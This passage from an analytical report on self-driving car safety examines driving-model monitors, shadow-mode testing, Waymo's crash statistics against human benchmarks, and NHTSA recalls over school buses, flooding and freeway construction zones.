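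On another dataset, with more common things such as roads and standard signs, Gemini found 97.7 percent of them, but 29 percent of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2 percent, and 18 percent of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false alarm could make the car stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. In a test with 9 unsafe and 91 safe paths, one group of these monitors caught five or six of the unsafe paths but flagged 28 to 44 of the safe ones. A group that took the lanes into account caught more unsafe paths and flagged 18 to 38 safe ones. Safety monitors that ignored the written reasoning caught at most four of the nine unsafe paths.

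A monitor with even the lowest of these false-alarm rates, about 20 percent, would be unusable if every alarm stopped the car. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor caught every unsafe plan, it would still raise about 2,000 false alarms for each real one. At ten plans a second, it would raise about two false alarms every second.

One remedy is to act only after several warnings in a row, but this delays the response and misses more dangers. *EvoEye* (2026) reports that its monitor detected only 34.7 percent of unsafe scenarios when it had to give ten consecutive warnings. If it checked ten times a second, ten warnings would take about a second, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 20 metres in that time.

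An accurate alarm may not improve the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for models that turn images and instructions into actions. Developers use these models in robots as well as cars. The monitors met the usual standards for detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when their alarms triggered an intervention, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting did better than never intervening, and only five did better than random alarms at the same rate. It isn't clear how far this applies to driving, but the result shows that a developer needs to test the monitor and the response together.

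### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods eventually fall back on stopping the car. That is usually sensible on a quiet street, but stopping just after a bend on a motorway may cause a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A minimal risk condition is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The stopped car is in a safe state only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

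After a fault, the car may do better to slow down early and drive on to a better place to stop. This is possible only if its sensors and brakes still work well enough to get it there. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety, and notes that monitors can limit how the car drives before conditions become unsafe.

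### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software receives live sensor data and computes how it would drive, but a human or an older version of the software drives the car. The developer records the new software's choices and compares them with what the car did. This exposes the software to real traffic without letting it endanger anybody. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* describes shadow mode as an acceptable way to keep development software safe during road tests.

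Liu and Feng describe Tesla's proposal to find rare events by looking for moments when its software and a human driver disagree, but they found no published details of how this works. A disagreement doesn't show which was right, and the comparison misses dangers that both overlook. If neither the driver nor the software notices a child between parked cars, both continue at the same speed and no disagreement is recorded.

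Shadow mode also has the main weakness of open-loop testing, because the software's decisions never affect the traffic. If a driver waits before turning left when the software would have turned, the recording can't show whether the oncoming driver would have braked.

A developer can try to fill this gap with closed-loop simulation. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test at a T-junction in which a safety driver took over from the software and let an oncoming vehicle pass. A simulation then continued from the moment of the takeover with the software in control. The simulated car turned first and the oncoming vehicle slowed down for it, which the paper presents as evidence that the software could have handled the turn. But the driver who gave way was simulated. The real vehicle drove through at 19 km/h, and nobody knows whether it would have slowed down if the car had turned first.

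## Crash records of driverless fleets

A crash record from public roads includes the reactions of real drivers, so nobody has to guess whether an oncoming car would have slowed down. Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That percentage depends as much on the estimate for human drivers as on the count of Waymo's own crashes, and the estimate is harder to get right.

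### Which crashes to count

American operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA. Until June 2025, they had to report every crash that caused any damage. Data on human drivers' crashes usually comes from police reports, which people generally have to file only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000. Many people don't file one even then. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

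The institute's study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), shows how much the definition of a crash matters. The researchers started with 1,692 reports that operators sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event was not really a crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

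Waymo's cars had 372 of these crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, leaving out freeways. The comparison changes completely with the choice of crashes:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
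| Police-reportable, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues base their main result on the 64 crashes, a cautious choice because 39 of them were only "maybe" reportable. The judgements are subjective, but they roughly match how often police involvement appeared in the records: across all operators, in 68 percent of the clear cases, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of those the researchers rejected.

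A fair comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo puts the 2022 US figures at 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

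### Roads, neighbourhoods and missing reports

Waymo's human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the company operates, with more weight given to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Robotaxis drive mainly in dense areas, where there are more passengers and more crashes, so this weighting raises the human crash rate. In data through July 2024, it raised the benchmark by 18 percent for crashes with an airbag deployment and by 29 percent for crashes with injuries, according to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025).

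Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It therefore counts 100 crashes for every 68 on record, which raises the benchmark by another 47 percent. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no estimate of underreporting for airbag deployments and people are more likely to report serious crashes.

Neither study can adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual totals. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, possibly because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night.

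The human crash rate also includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving. It is a lower standard than the "competent and careful human driver" in the draft UN rules, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average does not make a fleet safe.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers, its vehicles had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. It counts these crashes regardless of fault, including those with no other road user involved and those in which the Waymo had stopped on the road. It excludes crashes in which the Waymo was parked in a valid space or made no contact. The published differences imply that Waymo vehicles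 had 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024.

With only three serious crashes, chance could have changed the count substantially. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type:

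| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
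| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other types listed | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. The result has been stable. The peer-reviewed study behind the method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also found a 96 percent reduction at intersections after 56.7 million miles.

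Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the IIHS study suggests this is because other vehicles still run into Waymos from behind. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, a driverless Waymo hit the other vehicle twice and was hit 13 times. Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91 percent below the human rate, and its rate of being rear-ended was 40 percent below. The second difference could be chance, because its confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher.

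Waymo's larger dataset allows a rough check, with 88 rear-end crashes against the 169 expected of human drivers. Each two-car rear-end crash has one car in front, so human drivers would have been in front in about 85 of the 169. If Waymo's crashes divide in the same proportion as in the IIHS study, its cars were in front in about 76, only about 10 percent fewer. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from Waymo's cars hitting the car in front less often, which a careful driver can control much more than being hit from behind.

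The airbag figures fit this explanation. Waymo's cars were in about 80 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, but their own airbags deployed in only about 13 of them. In a rear-end crash, airbags are more likely to deploy in the rear car than in the one it hits.

### How far the corrections matter

Waymo's cars would still show fewer injury crashes than human drivers without the corrections to the human rate, but the reduction would be smaller. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Removing the neighbourhood adjustment as well would lower it to about 66 percent, assuming that this adjustment is still as large as in 2024.

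The estimated number of injuries prevented is more sensitive to how complete police reports are. In a September 2026 post, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and writes that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. This figure is the difference between the expected and actual numbers of injury crashes, and it would be about 510 if police reports were complete. Waymo describes its assumption of one injured person per crash as conservative, but that does not make 841 a minimum.

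Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's police-reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Only 6 of those 31 crashes had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's latest figures would change the 82 percent reduction to about 75 percent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much, which is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

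Both studies rely on the company's own mileage figures and crash reports. NHTSA can act against an operator that leaves something out, and it reached a consent order with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for failing to fully report a pedestrian crash. A serious crash seems unlikely to stay secret even if the company doesn't report it, but researchers have no independent count of the miles.

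### Two results for San Francisco

The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any of the five cities. The two figures measure different things:

| San Francisco | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
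|---|---|---|---|
| Data through | December 2024 | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 16.0 million | 16.0 million | 82.4 million |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 2.40 | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Difference | −35% | −76% | −90% |

Most of the disagreement disappears when both studies count injury crashes. The 35 percent figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo notes that Californian police data systematically miss many of these. Such underreporting would make human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS data look consistent with it, since injury crashes make up 53 percent of all police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 44 percent in Los Angeles and 29 percent in Phoenix, though Arizona's lower damage threshold of $300 explains some of the gap with Phoenix.

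The remaining difference comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is more than five times as high in Waymo's comparison. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo used a smaller area and gave extra weight to its busiest parts. Waymo's choice is closer to where its cars drive, but it involves more modelling.

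The number of miles driven by humans in the San Francisco area is also uncertain. The official figure rose by 29 percent between 2023 and 2024, which the researchers think may be a data error. If the 2023 figure also held for 2024, Waymo's crash rate in 2024 would be 46 percent below the human rate instead of 31 percent.

Chance also affects the estimated 35 percent reduction, which is based on 25 Waymo crashes. If the human rate is exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 4 to 58 percent. The later periods in Waymo's data add many more miles, but they also cover newer software and a larger service area, so they can't show whether the earlier estimate was wrong.

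For all four cities together, the IIHS interval is much narrower, at a reduction of 60 to 75 percent. San Francisco accounts for a third of Waymo's miles but only an eighth of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage to correct for this changes the overall reduction from 68 to 67 percent.

### Austin, and what zero crashes can show

Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The difference was about 4 percent, which means almost nothing with so little data. Waymo's cars had driven just 555,000 miles there without a human driver and had two police-reportable crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.93 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate. The data fit a true rate anywhere between about one-eighth of the human rate and almost four times the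 human rate.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.06 million miles in Austin without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. The company shows this as a 100 percent reduction from a human benchmark of 0.17 per million miles. At the human rate, the expected number of such crashes is:

21.06 × 0.17 ≈ 3.6

The chance of having none when the average is 3.6 is e^(−3.6), or about 3 percent. So Waymo's cars in Austin are probably safer than human drivers by this measure, but the data can't show by how much. A standard two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a 2.5 percent chance:

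ln(40) / 21.06 ≈ 0.175 serious crashes per million miles

That is slightly above the human benchmark. The 3/R rule, which puts the whole 5 percent on one side, gives a limit of 0.142, slightly below the benchmark. So whether the Austin result counts as statistically significant depends on which convention the analyst picked. Even with the lower limit, the true improvement could be as small as 16 percent.

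Waymo shows the same 100 percent reduction for three cities, although the evidence differs enormously:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | about 15% |

Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Los Angeles may already have ended. In late July 2026, a crash there left a woman critically injured. According to Waymo, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and struck the Waymo. Such a crash normally counts in the statistics, even if the robotaxi could not have prevented it. With one serious crash, the reduction in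 Los Angeles would be about 90 percent.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for one. According to IIHS figures, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable types of road, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

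News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, two of them within the period and cities that the company's figures cover:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, said that the crash killed a passenger in another car.
- In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. Less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). A copy of the company's federal report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.
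- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. The description comes from the police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

By these accounts, someone else started each crash. That is reassuring, but the crashes still belong in the rate because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

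Two fatal crashes instead of six would be a reduction of two-thirds, but a fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. A fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 286 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the human one, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. Waymo was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it may have passed that point since, if no other fatal crash occurred in the five cities.

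Reaching the number wouldn't be conclusive, because the benchmark is rough. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets kill fewer people, so the expected number for human drivers on Waymo's streets could be well below six.

Waymo's record gives no reason to think that deaths have fallen by 95 percent, as serious crashes have. For human drivers, only about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. Two of Waymo's three such crashes are probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, though these numbers are tiny.

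Waymo also cites simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but not about deaths from mistakes that only a machine would make, because those crashes are not in the human records.

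### What an average hides

Waymo's total combines every software version since 2020. The company argues, correctly, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, but a recent deterioration would barely change the combined figure. In June, Waymo (2026) reported the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, based on about 220 million miles driven through March. If the crash rate had doubled over the next three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79 percent.

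The figures also leave out much of Waymo's expansion, since they cover only surface streets in five cities, none of which gets much snow. By July 2026, Waymo was offering rides in more than ten cities and preparing to drive without a human in Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver, where snow is common. It had also begun testing a new type of vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. In August it announced driverless tests on freeways in Dallas.

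The reduction in injury crashes was at least 65 percent in each of the five cities, which is some evidence that the next city will also go well. But Waymo chose these cities, so they are not a random sample, and the next ones may be harder. The Bayesian calculations for a move to a new city showed that doubt about whether the old evidence applies can matter more than a large number of miles driven elsewhere.

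Rare dangers may not appear in the crash record at all. A fault that kills someone once in a billion miles has a 76 percent chance of causing no death in 271 million miles. One such fault would add only about 5 percent to the human rate of fatal crashes, so it needn't cancel out the benefits of automated driving. But the record provides just as little evidence about a hundred others like it until some of them have caused a crash.

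Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, is examining a case in which a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arms out. Other Waymos drove past ramp closures into construction sites, which led to a recall of nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

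### Fleets that publish no mileage

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox use different cars and software, so a low crash rate for Waymo is weak evidence about the other two. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, complains of "wide-eyed boosters" who expect self-driving cars from all three companies to transform road safety.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. American law requires companies to report crashes but not miles. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024, with or without a human supervisor, and Zoox had 10. Nobody outside Zoox can tell whether its record is closer to 10 crashes in 10 million miles, which would be excellent, or 10 in one million, which would be more than twice the human rate.

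The descriptions allow some comparison of the kinds of crash. T-bone collisions made up 29 percent of the police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars and 17 percent of those involving Waymo's. But a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean a high rate, because a company that has eliminated most of its rear-end crashes will have a larger share of other kinds. Cruise also drove mostly in San Francisco, and stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

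Tesla is even harder to assess. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period, and at first kept an employee in each car. An employee who can stop the car may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so a low crash rate on those trips wouldn't show that the software drives safely alone. The same problem applies to the far greater number of miles driven by Tesla's customers, who have to supervise the software themselves.

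Mileage figures would soon be useful, at least for ordinary crashes. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so under the 3/R rule a fleet would need only about 740,000 driverless miles without such a crash to show that it does better. IIHS wants companies to report their miles by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. Teoh and colleagues also ask NHTSA to record the type of crash and damage in a standard form, because reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

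## Investigations and recalls: situations driverless cars handled wrongly

Investigations and recalls capture some of the dangerous driving that crash statistics leave out, and they can also explain how a failure came about.

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and describe a remedy. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive. Its filings on school buses, flood water and closed freeway lanes are detailed enough to trace each failure from what the car detected to what Waymo changed, though the explanations of the causes come mostly from Waymo itself.

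### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

The software includes a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus it was waiting for, and drove on to make room.

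The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. Testing the priority feature alone would probably not have exposed the fault, because the feature had not changed. Tests of the new predictions could have shown an improvement if they measured accuracy across all road users. The fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions, so finding it would have required a closed-loop test in which the car had to wait at a bus for some time.

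The earliest known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour and continued before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

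By then, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In an email to the company, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned 19 incidents that the district had documented. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

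### The wrong answer of 12 January

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what followed. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

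The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the car without steering it. While the Waymo waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The sequence differed from that of the fault Waymo had corrected in November, although the two look similar. Here the software had stopped the car and asked for help, and a person made the error. Changing the software's priorities would not prevent that. The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". The NTSB was still investigating the school bus incidents in November, and there is no sign yet of a probable cause.

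On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

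The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair doesn't show whether it worked, because the periods before and after it differ greatly in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the repair and 60 after it. If the 60 were spread over the following 50 weeks, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.2, a drop of 73 percent. If they all happened in the 15 weeks before March, the rate was still 4 a week and the repair had achieved very little. The published information fits either case, but it does show that violations continued after Waymo had called the fixes sufficient.

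### Flood water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The defect was in how the software responded after detecting such water. On faster roads, it might slow the car without stopping it.

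Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One plausible cause is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous and most water on roads is shallow. If one detection in 500 involved impassable water, a car that always stopped would make 499 unnecessary stops in fast traffic for each necessary one. Depth is also hard to judge with a camera or laser scanner because the water's surface hides the road. These factors make the decision difficult but do not justify driving into the water.

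Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It did not change how the cars responded to flood water.

NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required an amended report describing one. No final remedy appears to have become public since.

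It is less clear whether the failure recurred. Koopman writes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that further problems followed the quick fixes for flooding, school buses and construction zones. He gives no dates for the floods, and Waymo's 6 May filing lists only the 20 April event.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognize closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes and entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day.

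Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults call for different tests. If the software failed to recognise the cones, testers need more kinds of cones, lighting and weather. If it recognised them but entered the closed lane to avoid a worse hazard, testers need scenes that include both cones and another hazard. Koopman suggests one such hazard, a queue of traffic that the car could avoid by using the closed lane.

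Waymo first filed the recall, for 3,871 vehicles, on 17 June and described the planned remedy only in general terms. The amended report of 2 July lists software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also added more remote assistance for cars that still enter a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The entries started again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to Waymo's next filing, number 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three cars entered lanes closed with cones, on 9 November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

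California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited two incidents. Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other cities. California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

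Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, while Rivers dates three entries to 9 November. There may have been two such incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters because an entry on 5 November can't be evidence that the update of 6 November failed, though the entries that Wilkins describes can.

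Reports also disagree about the size of the new recall, but 4,488 vehicles is almost certainly right. Rivers gives that figure, and so does Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. An early report, cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, gave 3,871, but somebody probably copied that from the June recall, which had the same number. The higher figure also fits the scope of the November recall, which covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

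Waymo filed that recall on 19 November without a final remedy. On the same day it filed another, about people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver told to wait would normally assume the order still held. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

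### Ordinary situations in new combinations

| | School buses | Flood water | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car detected | The bus, for which it slowed or stopped | Water that might be impassable | Sometimes not the construction zone |
| What it did | Drove on to make room, or after a wrong answer | Slowed down and drove on | Drove past closure signs or between cones |
| What Waymo changed | Software priorities | Where and when the cars drive | Handling of known closures, then software, then no freeway trips |
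| What happened next | More violations, at least one with a different sequence | More problems, according to Koopman | Eleven more entries |

Engineers could easily have foreseen that robotaxis would have to handle all of these situations. Drivers learn about school buses before they get a licence, floods are a familiar danger in Texas, and roadworks are common on freeways.

The engineer might not have listed the variants that caused trouble, such as a bus that the software identifies as blocked by the car, or an officer who disappears behind a passing van. Each variant combines familiar elements, like Koopman's two people with stop signs. A coverage measure with one bin for "school bus" would have counted the situation as tested even if no test included a long wait.

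Recall records probably overrepresent familiar situations, because a recall usually requires a failure that people can recognise and describe, and repetition helps. A single strange mistake in a situation nobody has a name for may never lead to a recall. A single event was enough in the flood case, but it involved a hazard that everyone understands. The records therefore don't show that exotic situations are harmless.

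The closed-lane cases also show how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not, but the next Waymo reaches the same cones running much the same software. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on three days, so they may be evidence of only three or four distinct situations. All 13 still matter for assessing the danger, because they exposed road workers to several cars in one day.

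### What a passed regression test shows

After changing the software, developers run regression tests. They repeat earlier tests, including those of situations that once caused a failure, to check that the repair works and that nothing else has broken. Waymo writes that it released the school bus correction after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.

Suppose the engineers recreated all 12 cited school bus encounters in simulation, and the new software stayed stopped in every one. Even if the 12 were a random sample of difficult encounters, the software could still fail in 22 percent of such encounters, because at that rate it would pass all 12 about 5 percent of the time:

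0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The real evidence would be even weaker, because the engineers would have designed the repair around these cases. The cases also all come from the old software. If the new version stops and waits longer, it will encounter situations that the old version never did, such as sending a question to remote assistance while other cars pass the bus.

A regression test is still worth running because it gives good evidence that a particular fault in a particular situation has gone, and a failed test stops a bad release. Testers can learn more by varying each case, for example by changing the number of lanes, the length of the stop, the direction of approach and the behaviour of other drivers. If the fault disappears in the original case but remains in the variations, the repair was too narrow.

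The school bus fault also began with an update. Any later change to the prediction software could disrupt the same decision, so the bus tests have to run on every release, even those that don't change the code for buses.

Koopman argues that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes, and asks whether there are others the public hasn't heard about. He also objects that the company issued recalls only after prominent news stories, though he acknowledges that this is a correlation. The record supports his doubt about the fixes better than his complaint about slowness. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood incident. But its safety committee began reviewing the construction-zone problem nine days after the first car entered one in Phoenix, and by then five more cars had done the same.

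Waymo describes its November recalls as standard steps in "validating and refining" its technology. Software does improve this way, but repeated testing on a public freeway can endanger people working in a closed lane.

### Testing the person as well

The bus incident of 12 January would not show up in a test of the driving software alone. When the car stopped and sent its question, the tester would have to answer it. If the tester always answered correctly, the car would pass every time.

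With remote assistance, the system under test includes the remote agent, the video the agent sees, the wording of the question and the rule for using the answer. Each can fail separately. The car may fail to ask when it should, the picture may be too small to show a school bus's stop arm, the agent may answer a slightly different question from the one intended, or the answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

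The rule for using the answer matters more than it might seem. Suppose the car's own sensors indicate a 90 percent chance that the bus signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. If the agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 percent

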